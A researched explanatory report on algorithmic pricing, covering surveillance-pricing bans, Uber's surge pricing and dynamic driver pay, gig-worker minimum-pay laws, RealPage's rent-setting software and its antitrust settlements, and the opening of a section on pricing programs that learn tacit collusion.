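*New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026) describes the draft's examples of harmful pricing, including a food delivery company that charges more to people who seem unable to leave home. Giving these customers notice would do little for them, since they still could not go elsewhere. The Center for American Progress's *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* argues that the agency should also limit harmful uses of personal data. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, raised the opposite concern that the policy might discourage discounts. It asked the FTC whether the duty to give notice covers only prices above a retailer's normal one, which would require a way to establish the normal price.

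Other governments have chosen bans. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland have them. Seattle adopted one in October 2026. New York State's legislature passed a ban in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November.

New York City's council approved its own ban by 44 votes to 5 on November 12. Once in force, the law would forbid businesses to use algorithms and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same product, even if they disclosed the practice. The penalty would be up to $1,000 per violation. Loyalty schemes could still reward past purchases, and shops could still offer discounts to veterans, teachers and older people who volunteer their status. Insurance and pricing based on credit reports would be exempt.

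Under such a ban, the seller with three buyers could not use personal data to charge the first buyer 10 or to offer the third a price of 3. The third buyer would depend on qualifying for one of the permitted discounts. The ban also appears to allow the shop to show new parents expensive thermometers first, since each product would still have one price.

Legislators passed the laws before there was much evidence of how common the practice is. Smalley notes that many people suspect grocers, airlines and ride-hailing companies of using it widely, but that public evidence is limited. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) reports a growing number of class actions over such prices, which may force companies to disclose more. In October, the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. They include Uber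 and DoorDash, whose software sets both what the customer pays and what the driver earns.

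## Fares and drivers' pay in ride-hailing

For years, ride-hailing platforms such as Uber paid drivers a fixed share of the fare, so drivers' pay rose and fell in proportion to fares. In Britain, Uber calculated the fare from the trip's time and distance and kept a commission of 20%, later 25%. At the later rate, a driver received £15 from a £20 fare. Uber has since stopped tying pay to fares in this way in Britain and much of the United States, so evidence from the commission years may not apply to the present system.

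### Surge pricing and the wild goose chase

Surge pricing raises fares when and where riders want more cars than nearby drivers can supply. Some riders then wait or take the bus, and some drivers move to the area. The higher fares also prevent long pick-ups, as Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017) explain in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*. When the fare is too low, riders use up the idle drivers, and the app has to send cars to riders far away. Drivers carry nobody on the way to these riders, which makes the shortage worse.

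Suppose a district has 100 drivers and each ride takes 15 minutes. With *I* idle drivers, the nearest one needs 30/√*I* minutes to reach a rider.

| Idle drivers | Minutes to reach the rider | Drivers on their way to riders | Drivers carrying riders | Rides per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5 | 16 | 48 | 192 |
| 16 | 7.5 | 28 | 56 | 224 |
| 4 | 15 | 48 | 48 | 192 |
| 1 | 30 | 66 | 33 | 132 |

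These drivers can provide at most about 224 rides an hour. If 250 people an hour request one and the app accepts them all, no idle drivers are left, drivers take longer to reach riders, and the number of rides falls. It keeps falling until the wait puts off enough riders, perhaps at 132 rides an hour. Drivers earn less as this happens, so some go home. A fare high enough to cut requests to 224 an hour would get more people to their destinations than the lower fare.

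A constantly high fare would also work, but it would needlessly turn riders away at quiet times. The later version of the paper, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, adds that some changes to the matching algorithm can prevent the problem too.

Surge prices also affect where drivers go. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, a study on Uber's own website, used an outage that hid the map of surge prices from some drivers in ten cities. Seeing the map explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to go, and raised their revenue on surge trips by up to 70%.

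### Who gains from surge pricing

In *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, Castillo (2025) used a model built on Uber's records from Houston in spring 2017 to compare surge pricing with a uniform price chosen by Uber. He estimated that for every $20 riders spent, surge pricing left them 71 cents better off, drivers 20 cents worse off and Uber 10 cents worse off. Total surplus rose by 2.15% of revenue.

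Riders at every income level gained, which weakens the objection that surge pricing reserves cars for the rich. Drivers who worked long hours lost the most, especially women. Tang's study of two Chinese cities, *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?*, found a similar split. Full-time drivers earned 7.8% less a week under surge pricing, while part-timers worked 17% more hours and earned 21.3% more.

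Uber's own loss is odd for a company that maximises profit, but the estimate covers only current profit. A growing company may accept less profit now to win riders for later.

*Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) gives an earlier and much larger estimate of what riders gain from the service as a whole. Uber rounded its surge multipliers, so riders in almost identical conditions sometimes saw different prices. Using these differences and nearly 50 million observations, the paper calculated that each dollar spent on UberX, the company's standard service, gave riders $1.60 of surplus, for a total of about $6.8 billion across the United States in 2015. Both estimates date from before Uber separated fares from drivers' pay in most places, so neither measures how that change affected drivers.

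### Cutting the link between fare and pay

Under the newer system, the rider sees an upfront fare and the driver sees a separate offer. Uber does not publish its formula, but a simple profit-maximising program would choose the fare and the pay that maximise

(fare − pay) × chance that the rider accepts the fare × chance that a driver accepts the pay

Suppose a rider has agreed to pay £20. On a slow evening, the chance that a driver accepts the trip is 90% at £15 and 80% at £12. The expected profit is £4.50 if the program offers £15 and £6.40 if it offers £12, so it offers £12. On a busy evening, when drivers have more trips to choose from, the chance at £12 might be only 40%. The expected profit from that offer would then fall to £3.20, so the program offers £15. The rider pays the same on both evenings, but the program prices the driver's labour individually, according to how much the driver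 needs the trip.

Setting the rider's fare and the driver's pay separately can also allow trips that a commission would prevent. Suppose a rider would pay £14 to reach a village from which the driver must return empty, and the driver needs £12 to accept the trip. A 25% commission leaves the driver £10.50, so the driver refuses. With separate prices, the trip goes ahead and both rider and driver can gain.

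Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company's focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". That could mean matching drivers to trips better, or paying less to drivers who will accept less. An outsider cannot tell which without data on both fares and drivers' pay.

Data comparing fares with drivers' pay are scarce. *FairFare* (2025), a project that pools American drivers' records, gathered data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers between 2017 and 2024. On average, riders paid $24.71 per ride, and drivers received $13.60 plus $2.82 in tips. The difference includes fees as well as Uber's share.

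### Trip records from 258 British drivers

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford, is the largest study of dynamic pay in Britain. It uses data obtained under data-protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit group that campaigns for gig workers, requested the data from Uber on behalf of 258 drivers. Uber sent 40 or more files per driver. Together, the files covered over 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They had no number linking a trip to its payment, so the researchers matched the two by their timestamps.

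Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and across Britain by that summer. The hourly figures below compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation but before deducting fuel, insurance and other costs. Uber's earlier share is the commission it charged until February 2022, because the data don't include the next year's fares.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
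| Pay per hour logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour fetching or carrying riders | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |

Pay per logged-in hour fell by 14%, but pay per hour spent fetching and carrying passengers fell by only 3%, so most of the loss came from drivers spending more time waiting. The two measures imply that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on jobs before the change and 53% after it. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. Uber does not pay for waiting time, although a British employment tribunal counted it as work and the Supreme Court agreed in 2021.

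Of 114 drivers who worked throughout the two years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips and lost money on others, where the driver's pay exceeded the fare.

Uber said it did not recognise the study's figures. When the BBC had asked about earlier reports of very high shares, a spokesman replied that they were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the company's share had been stable for years. The unchanged mean of 25% supports this. But Uber's share tends to be higher on more expensive trips, so averaging the percentages understates its share of total fares. For example, a 25% commission on a £10 fare and a £30 fare gives Uber £10. If it takes 10% of the cheaper fare and 40% of the other, its average share is still 25%, but it keeps £13.

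Binns and colleagues estimate that Uber's margin per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. This is the study's weakest comparison because the earlier period, January 2020 to February 2022, includes the pandemic and a year when the commission was still 20%. The study also reports no inflation adjustment, although British prices rose sharply between the two periods.

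The sample may also be unrepresentative, because these 258 drivers, out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain, had signed up with a campaign group. Their age and sex were roughly typical, but drivers whose pay had fallen had the most reason to join, so even a before-and-after comparison of the same people could exaggerate the decline. The study had no comparison group of drivers without dynamic pricing. Drivers also told the researchers that Uber had recruited heavily, which would lengthen their waits for work under any pay formula. The records are good evidence that these drivers' pay got worse, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm caused it.

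### A buyer's power over pay

Monopsony is market power on the buyer's side, such as an employer's power over wages. Suppose an hour of driving is worth £20 to the only platform in town, and four drivers would work for at least £8, £10, £13 and £17 an hour. Competing platforms would bid pay up towards £20, and all four would work. A single platform that must pay everyone the same would make the most profit by paying £13, which attracts only three drivers.

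| Pay rule | Drivers working | Platform's profit | Drivers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate, £13 | 3 | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Individual rates of £8, £10, £13 and £17 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Minimum of £17 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Minimum above £20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To attract the fourth driver, the platform would have to raise pay for the other three as well, so it uses only three. If it can set a separate rate for each driver, it can add the fourth without paying the others more, and it keeps the entire gain. A minimum rate of £17 also brings in the fourth driver, but most of the gain goes to the drivers.

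Nobody has established how much of this power Uber has. Hall (2026) notes in the research review *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* that drivers often use several apps, and cites an estimate that the typical driver works 1.92% more hours when pay rises by 1%. A lone platform facing that response would pay drivers about 66% of what an hour of their work was worth to it. Competition from other apps should raise that share, but a driver who has borrowed to buy a car is less free to leave.

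Secret pay formulas further weaken drivers' bargaining position. When the commission is a fixed percentage, a union can demand that it return from 25% to 20%, and any driver can check whether it has. Under a secret formula, the company can raise one part of pay while lowering another, and drivers cannot verify whether they have gained. Uber bars British drivers from asking passengers what they paid. In late 2024 it began showing drivers its average weekly share, but not its share of each fare.

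Binns and colleagues tested how well drivers could still use past experience to predict their pay. A model trained on trips from 2022 predicted pay in 2023 far less accurately than guessing the average would have. A model trained on trips from 2023 explained 89% of the variation in pay in 2024, so the new system was regular enough to learn from thousands of pooled trips. A single driver, who sees one offer at a time and must accept or refuse it, has much less information. Drivers in Massachusetts now have a union that can bargain for them as a group, and it was negotiating its first contract in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers demand better pay, protections* (2026).

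### Minimum pay and the problem of entry

Raising pay per trip does not necessarily raise pay per hour. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023), a study with two authors from Uber, found that drivers earned more per hour at first after the company raised fares. They then worked longer hours and waited longer between trips, until hourly earnings were about where they had started. Each extra driver delays the others without compensating them, like the cars on Pigou's narrow road. The platform has little reason to object, because waiting drivers cost it nothing and shorten pick-up times.

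New York City's minimum-pay formula, in force since February 2019, makes drivers' waiting time costly for the platform. It divides an amount for each trip's miles and minutes by the utilisation rate, the share of working time that drivers spend with passengers. If the miles and minutes come to $9, the minimum pay for the trip is $15 at a utilisation rate of 60% and $18 at 50%. The formula builds on a report for the city's taxi regulator by Parrott and Reich (2018), who aimed for drivers to earn $17.22 an hour after expenses, equivalent to a $15 wage for an employee.

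*New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* (Koustas, Parrott and Reich, 2020) found that drivers' pay rose by about 9% in the first year of the city's pay standard, while fares rose only slightly more than in Chicago, which had no such rule. Two of the three authors had helped design the policy, but they had data on 500 million trips. Uber and Lyft also stopped accepting new drivers and limited access to their apps at slow times, which kept newcomers from reducing the gain in pay.

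The companies later used the same limits to hold pay down. WageIndicator's *What NYC's 5% Ride-Hailing Pay Increase Really Means* explains that the companies locked drivers out at quiet hours to keep utilisation above 53% and avoid a higher minimum pay rate. The drivers' union told amNY that some members lost up to 25% of their income. In June 2025 the regulator raised the minimum by 5% and changed the rules to discourage lockouts. Even so, the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *License Pause Report* (2026) put median weekly earnings before expenses at roughly $1,100 to $1,400, in line with levels since 2021.

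Limits on drivers' access to the app take away flexibility that drivers value, even when they raise pay. Hall's review cites an estimate that the typical Uber driver gets more than twice as much surplus from flexible work as from a job with fixed hours.

Seattle's minimum-pay law for delivery couriers, which took effect in January 2024, shows what can happen when pay per delivery is raised but new couriers can still join freely. It requires at least $5 per delivery, or $0.44 a minute plus $0.74 a mile if that is more. An, Garin and Kovak (2025), in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, compared couriers there with couriers elsewhere in Washington State. Base pay per delivery doubled, but lower tips cancelled over a third of the increase. The most active couriers also waited longer and drove further between jobs, and they completed fewer deliveries. After the first month, their monthly earnings were no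 higher than they would have been without the law.

The city's study is more favourable. It found that pay had risen to $16 an hour, including time spent looking for work, and that orders had increased, according to KUOW's *Seattle says gig workers are earning more since 2022 minimum pay law*. DoorDash says the law led to nearly a million fewer orders. The city also found that more couriers had signed up, as An and colleagues' explanation predicts.

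Seattle has had a separate pay minimum for ride-hailing drivers since 2021, now part of a state law. In 2025, companies had to pay drivers at least $21.55 for a 20-minute, five-mile trip within the city, based on the rates in Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Notice of Rights*. Reason's opinion article *Seattle's minimum wage laws backfired on Uber and Lyft* (2026) blames the minimum for a 40% rise in fares and a fall in trips. The local union, Drivers Union, blames Uber. Its *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025) calculates from tax data that the amount Uber kept per trip rose from $4.69 in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024, more than twice as fast as driver pay. Neither account separates the law's effect from other changes in those years. The union now wants a limit on the number of drivers, which would protect the hourly pay of those already working.

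Another proposal in Hall's review is to cap the difference between the fare and the driver's pay. If a platform could keep at most $5 a trip, it could earn more only by providing more trips. The cap has to be a fixed amount, because under a percentage cap the platform could keep more by raising fares. It must also cover any extra fees the platform might add.

### The European Union's directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, focuses on workers' legal status and on the algorithms that manage them. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). Member states must make it easier to establish whether these workers are really employees. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that affect them, and workers can contest significant decisions and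 have a person review them (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

The directive sets no minimum rate and no limit on a platform's share. It would affect pay indirectly, by giving workers and their unions some of the information they need to bargain and by giving those who turn out to be employees the protection of national wage laws.

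The EU's Platform Work Directive has had little time to have an effect. Only Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania met the December 2, 2026 deadline to write it into national law, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). Unions warn that some of the other member states plan to weaken their existing protections. Germany had no draft bill a month before the deadline. Its upper house wants food-delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly instead of through subcontractors, a proposal that Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support in *Employees without Employers*.

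## Rent-setting software shared by competing landlords

Thousands of companies rent out apartments in the United States, so a landlord who asks too much should lose tenants to a nearby building. Even the largest property manager, Greystar, runs only about 950,000 of the roughly 22 million rented homes in buildings with five or more units. But many competing landlords now set rents using software from one Texas company, RealPage, whose products recommend rents for about 4.2 million apartments.

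Regulators measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the squares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. The Department of Justice considers a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) found that the apartment market scores below 80 in each of the ten cities they studied most closely when shares are calculated by owner. Calculating shares by pricing software instead raises Seattle's score to nearly 3,000.

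### From private leases to a recommended rent

RealPage sells three pricing products: YieldStar, its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought from its main competitor in December 2017. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how they worked before a recent settlement. YieldStar and AIRM used confidential records from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. They pulled these records from the programs that landlords use to collect rent and manage leases. LRO relied on data each landlord entered, which sometimes included private information about rivals.

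These records contain much that a rival could not learn from advertisements. *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield* (Nguyen, 2026) mentions the discounts landlords offered and the apartments about to become available.

In AIRM, one model predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment, and two others predict whether current tenants will renew. The software uses these predictions to estimate supply and demand in the building, then recommends a rent for each floor plan. Rules called guardrails could override this recommendation. One of them raised the recommended rent once a floor plan reached its target occupancy.

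The property manager could accept the recommendation, review it, or let the software accept it automatically. According to the Justice Department's complaint, anyone who rejected a recommendation had to give a business reason for each floor plan. The news organisation ProPublica reported that managers accepted 80–90% of recommendations.

RealPage says that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than its competitors' rents. It says the software uses pooled, anonymised data to estimate how sensitive tenants are to price, and so how far to raise or lower a rent. But tenants are much more sensitive to a rise at one building than to a rise at every building in the area. The software's effect on rents depends on which sensitivity it estimates.

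### One building's profit or everyone's

Suppose two similar buildings have 100 apartments each, and each occupied apartment costs its owner $400 a month. At a rent of $1,200, each building has 80 tenants. If one owner raises the rent by $100, that building loses ten tenants, and two of them move to the other building.

| First building's rent | Second building's rent | First building's tenants | First owner's profit | Second owner's profit |
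|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | $1,200 | 80 | $64,000 | $64,000 |
| $1,300 | $1,300 | 72 | $64,800 | $64,800 |
| $1,210 | $1,300 | 81 | $65,610 | $63,180 |

When both owners charge $1,200, neither can gain by changing its rent unless the other does too. Both would earn more at $1,300, but then either could gain another $810 by cutting its own rent to $1,210. The cut would cost the other owner $1,620, but a competing landlord ignores that loss. Competition therefore brings rents back to $1,200.

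A program that maximises the owners' combined profit would not recommend the cut, which lowers that profit by $810. It would keep both rents at $1,300 and leave 16 more apartments empty, even though tenants would pay far more than the $400 each one costs. This is the same kind of loss that a monopoly causes, although neither owner has grown.

Pricing software can also help a landlord respond to changes in demand. If demand falls and the landlord keeps last year's rent, apartments stay empty even though both landlord and tenant would benefit from filling them. Software that detects the fall and lowers the rent sooner creates surplus. When demand rises, the software raises rents sooner, which hurts tenants but allocates scarce apartments to the people who will pay most for them.

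Quick pricing and coordination both push rents up in a boom. In a recession, quick pricing pushes rents down while coordination still pushes them up, so Calder-Wang and Kim wanted records that covered one.

### Lower rents in the recession, higher rents afterwards

The data cover 2005 to 2019 and the 50 largest metropolitan markets. By 2019, they included 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments, about half of all market-rate rental apartments in the United States. A commercial data company surveyed the buildings' asking rents and occupancy each year.

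No public register shows which landlords use pricing software, so Calder-Wang and Kim built their own from archived lists of users from an industry conference, software companies' press releases about new customers, and property managers' web pages. They assumed that companies kept the software once they adopted it, which is reasonable because about 96% of RealPage's customers renewed each year. By 2019, such software was used in a quarter of the buildings and a third of the apartments, and by all 20 of the largest property managers. The total was close to what RealPage's disclosures implied.

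The main weakness is that the data list each building's manager only for 2019. If a manager that used the software took over a building in 2015, the study may count the building as a user for years before that. Such mistakes would tend to hide differences between users and non-users rather than create them.

Calder-Wang and Kim compared buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. From 2008 to 2010, during the financial crisis and its aftermath, buildings with the software charged lower rents and had fewer vacancies than those without it. The difference in rents was larger where unemployment rose more. After 2013, as the economy recovered, buildings with the software charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Landlords who adopted the software may have differed in other ways, but the pattern persisted when the researchers predicted each manager's adoption from how common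 the software was in the other cities where that manager worked.

The recession results are good evidence that the software made landlords respond faster. Faster pricing would also produce the recovery results, so they provide little evidence about whether landlords coordinated.

In a second, more suggestive comparison, users of the same software charged higher rents and had more empty apartments in neighbourhoods where more buildings used it. Strong local demand would also raise rents, but it should reduce vacancies. The number of buildings using the other company's software made no significant difference. Higher costs in those neighbourhoods could still explain both the higher rents and the vacancies.

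### Testing whose profit the rents maximise

To account for costs, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between apartments. A 1% rent increase at one building reduces demand for that building by about 3.3%, but the same increase at every large, professionally managed building reduces demand for those buildings by only 1.3%.

The two-building example shows how researchers can use such estimates to tell whether landlords are maximising their own profits or their combined profit. Suppose a researcher sees both buildings charging $1,300 with 72 tenants each, but doesn't know their costs. The demand figures imply that an occupied apartment costs $580 if each owner is maximising only their own profit, and $400 if the rents maximise the owners' combined profit.

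A building's markup, the gap between rent and cost, depends on how closely its competitors resemble it, but its true cost should not. The researcher can therefore calculate costs for many buildings under each assumption and check which set of costs is less correlated with how similar nearby competitors are.

Before RealPage bought LRO, this test favoured the hypothesis that users of the same software maximised their joint profits. The test statistic was 2.93 for RealPage's users and 2.67 for LRO's, both above the 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. The result held when all the buildings under one property manager were treated as having a single owner. The test found no significant evidence that RealPage's users coordinated with LRO's.

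For 2018 and 2019, after RealPage bought LRO, the test could not clearly distinguish full coordination among all of RealPage's customers from competition. That fits RealPage's statement that it ran LRO separately from its other products and that neither side could read the other's database.

The model also roughly separates the effects of coordination and faster pricing. In Seattle in 2009, when few landlords used the software, coordination added little to rents and faster pricing lowered them, so users charged less than they would have without the software. By 2019 both effects were raising rents there, and coordination mattered much more than it had in 2009.

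### Why estimates of the cost range from $25 to $70

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that in 2019 coordination raised the markup by about $25 per apartment per month, or 1.7% of the average rent in their ten cities. They put the national total at about $1.5 billion a year, but $25 a month for 4.2 million apartments is $105 million a month, which matches their own monthly total and comes to $1.26 billion a year.

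Calder-Wang and Kim showed a figure of $53 when they presented the study at an FTC conference in February 2026. The paper gives the same figure for a scenario in which RealPage eventually coordinates rents across all its customers, including LRO's.

In 2024 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, the CEA, estimated the cost to tenants at $70 a month, or 4% of rent.

| Estimate | Monthly cost per apartment | Year | Who coordinates | National cost per year |
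|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, main result | $25 | 2019 | Users of the same program | $1.26 billion |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, slides | $53 | 2019 | All of RealPage's customers | $2.7 billion |
| CEA | $70 | 2023 | Users of the same program | $3.8 billion |

Higher rents explain only a small part of why the CEA's estimate is larger. If $70 is 4% of rent, the average rent was about $1,750, and 1.7% of that is about $30. The rest of the difference comes from the method. The CEA had no data on individual buildings, so it used average rents and software use in each metropolitan area. It also assumed that landlords were coordinating, citing an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study as support, so the $70 is not independent evidence of coordination.

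The $25 figure is the best supported because it assumes only the kind of coordination that the test favoured. The $53 figure depends on a merger of the two systems that had not happened by 2019.

### Other ways that rents could rise

Calder-Wang and Kim describe their result in their slides as "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing", because they never saw the software's code. They tested only whether rents look like those that would maximise joint profit, and rents could look that way for several reasons.

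RealPage might have programmed the software to maximise joint profit, but a simple statistical error could have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose the software's data only cover times when the two buildings raised their rents together. It would estimate that a building loses eight tenants for every $100 increase, instead of the ten it loses when it raises its rent alone. If it then maximised one building's profit using that estimate, it would recommend $1,300, the rent that maximises the owners' combined profit.

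The economist Joseph Harrington argues that a software company should want to recommend competitive prices, because a landlord who could earn more by undercutting the recommendation has little reason to buy it. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that landlords earn more from coordinated rents as more of them join, which could help the company keep its customers.

Pooled information can also raise rents without coordination. A landlord who learns that the building across the street is full can raise the rent without fear of losing tenants to it. Other landlords may have been charging less than the most profitable rent, because many property managers try to keep their buildings full even when a higher rent with a few vacancies would earn more. If both owners in the example had been charging $1,100 for this reason, software that found the best rent for each owner separately would still raise both rents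 to $1,200. Calder-Wang and Kim note that this would make tenants worse off, but that using market power a landlord already has is not illegal. They doubt that it explains their results, because occupancy should then rise, not fall, as more landlords in a neighbourhood adopt the software.

The gain from coordination also shrinks when apartments are scarce. If each building had only 72 apartments, competing owners would already charge $1,300, the rent at which every apartment is taken, so coordination could not raise profits. With 76 apartments each, competing owners would charge $1,250, so coordination would add $50 to the rent instead of $100.

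Buildings in the ten cities were about 95% full, and the test allows for costs that rise steeply as a building fills up. But the $25 is the difference in markups at the observed occupancy. If coordination ended, buildings would fill further and their costs would rise, so rents might fall by less than $25. The estimate also leaves out landlords without the software, who can charge more when their competitors do. Calder-Wang and Kim think this omission makes $25 an underestimate, but they did not calculate the two effects combined.

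### The lawsuits

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices but lets them charge the same price if each decides alone. Tenants began suing RealPage and its customers in October 2022. The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large property companies as defendants in January 2025.

The government alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share private data through RealPage. It also alleged that they had agreed to align their prices by using software they knew was designed for that purpose. The data-sharing charge does not require proof that the software maximised joint profit. Both charges require proof of an agreement, which no statistical test of rents can provide. The government also alleged that RealPage had monopolised the market for rent-setting software because competitors could not match its store of private data.

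RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The American Antitrust Institute, a group that favours strict enforcement, questioned the terms. In May 2026 the government told the court that the terms fully resolved the problem (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). A judge approved the settlement later that month (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

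Nine states are still suing RealPage. The company argued that the federal settlement left them nothing to sue over, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. By October 2, 2026, the court had refused to throw out their case. The states have settled with Greystar and with LivCor, a Blackstone company that agreed to pay $7 million and stop using other landlords' private data to set rents, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026).

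The tenants' own lawsuits ended in October 2026, when a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth nearly $360 million (Law360, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). The settlements cover anyone who rented an apartment in a building licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the companies deny wrongdoing and the court did not decide who was right.

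The fund covers just over seven years of rent but equals less than three and a half months of the $1.26 billion annual estimate. The gap may be because an agreement is hard to prove, or because a settlement spares both sides the risk of a trial.

The tenants' settlements also limit what other governments can recover. Under a ruling reported in Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington State may still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not compensation for their residents.

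### What the settlement lets the software do

The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) allows RealPage to keep selling rent recommendations to competing landlords, but mainly restricts the data behind them. It sets different rules for calculating rents and for training the models that calculate them.

To calculate a rent, the software may use the building's own private records and any public information, such as advertised rents. It generally may not use other owners' private records. However, if a building has less than two years of history and its owner has no comparable building, the software may use records from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area, but not the same records for two competing buildings. It may also keep using some survey data that RealPage collected before October 2024.

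RealPage may train its models on other landlords' private records if the records are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases. It may use private rent data only to train the model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. The three existing AIRM models may distinguish between states but not between cities, and other models trained on such data must not distinguish between places at all.

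The settlement also changes how the software handles its recommendations:

- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and must choose their own limits for automatic acceptance.
- A limit on how far a rent can fall from one day to the next must be matched by an equal limit on how far it can rise.
- The software may not lower a building's target number of leases, except by rounding. This removes one way of keeping apartments empty to support higher rents.
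- RealPage may not discuss pricing strategies, or trends based on private data, at meetings of its customers.

These rules make it harder for the software to recommend rents from rivals' current plans, but none of them specifies whose profit a recommendation must maximise. A building's own records could still lead to the statistical error described earlier, because they show how many tenants it had at each rent but not what competitors charged at the time. The software is allowed to use advertised rents, so it could correct this error, but only if RealPage designed it to.

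In *Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked how the settlement terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. It also pointed out that the ban on using rivals' private records to calculate rents does not cover information that a landlord enters about a competitor. RealPage is barred from sharing this information with other owners or training its models on it, but the text does not clearly prevent the software from using it for the landlord who entered it. In its explanation of the terms, the Justice Department says that recommendations will use only an owner's own private data and public information.

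RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said that the Justice Department had blessed the legality of the company's past and planned product changes in the settlement, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. A court-appointed monitor will check for three years that RealPage follows the settlement's terms.

### State and city bans

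In 2024 San Francisco became the first city to ban rent-setting software that uses competitors' private data, and Philadelphia and Minneapolis later passed their own bans. In October 2025 New York became the first state to ban landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several owners. RealPage sued the next month, arguing that the law violates free speech because it forbids even advice based on public information.

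California took a different approach with a law that applies to all industries and has been in effect since January 2026. It forbids companies to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce others into adopting the algorithm's recommendations. Landlords there can still use RealPage's software to respond quickly to the market. Laws about shared algorithms do not cover sellers whose separate programs learn to keep prices high without exchanging data.

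## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to. If each expects the others to follow a price cut, none has a reason to cut first. Economists call this tacit collusion. In early laboratory experiments with people, it was common with two sellers and almost unknown with four or more. Pricing programs might achieve it more easily, because they can track rivals' prices constantly and respond within minutes.

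### A market with two programs

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) introduced the simulated market that most later experiments use. In each period, two firms set their prices simultaneously and then see each other's prices. Customers buy from either firm or neither, and mostly prefer the cheaper one. Each unit costs 1 to make. The table shows profits per 100 potential customers.

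| First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

If the firms met only once, they would compete like the owners of the two apartment buildings. Both would charge 1.47, the competitive price, whereas a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. When both firms charge 1.92, either can gain about 7 by cutting its price to 1.66 for one period. But if the cut leads to even one period in which both charge 1.47, the firm that made it loses about 11. So in a repeated game, a firm that cares about future profits may do best to keep its price at 1.92.

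The profit-gain index measures how far the firms have moved from competition towards monopoly:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 when the firms earn the competitive profit and 1, or 100%, when they earn the monopoly profit. An average profit of 32 gives 9.7/11.4, or about 85%.

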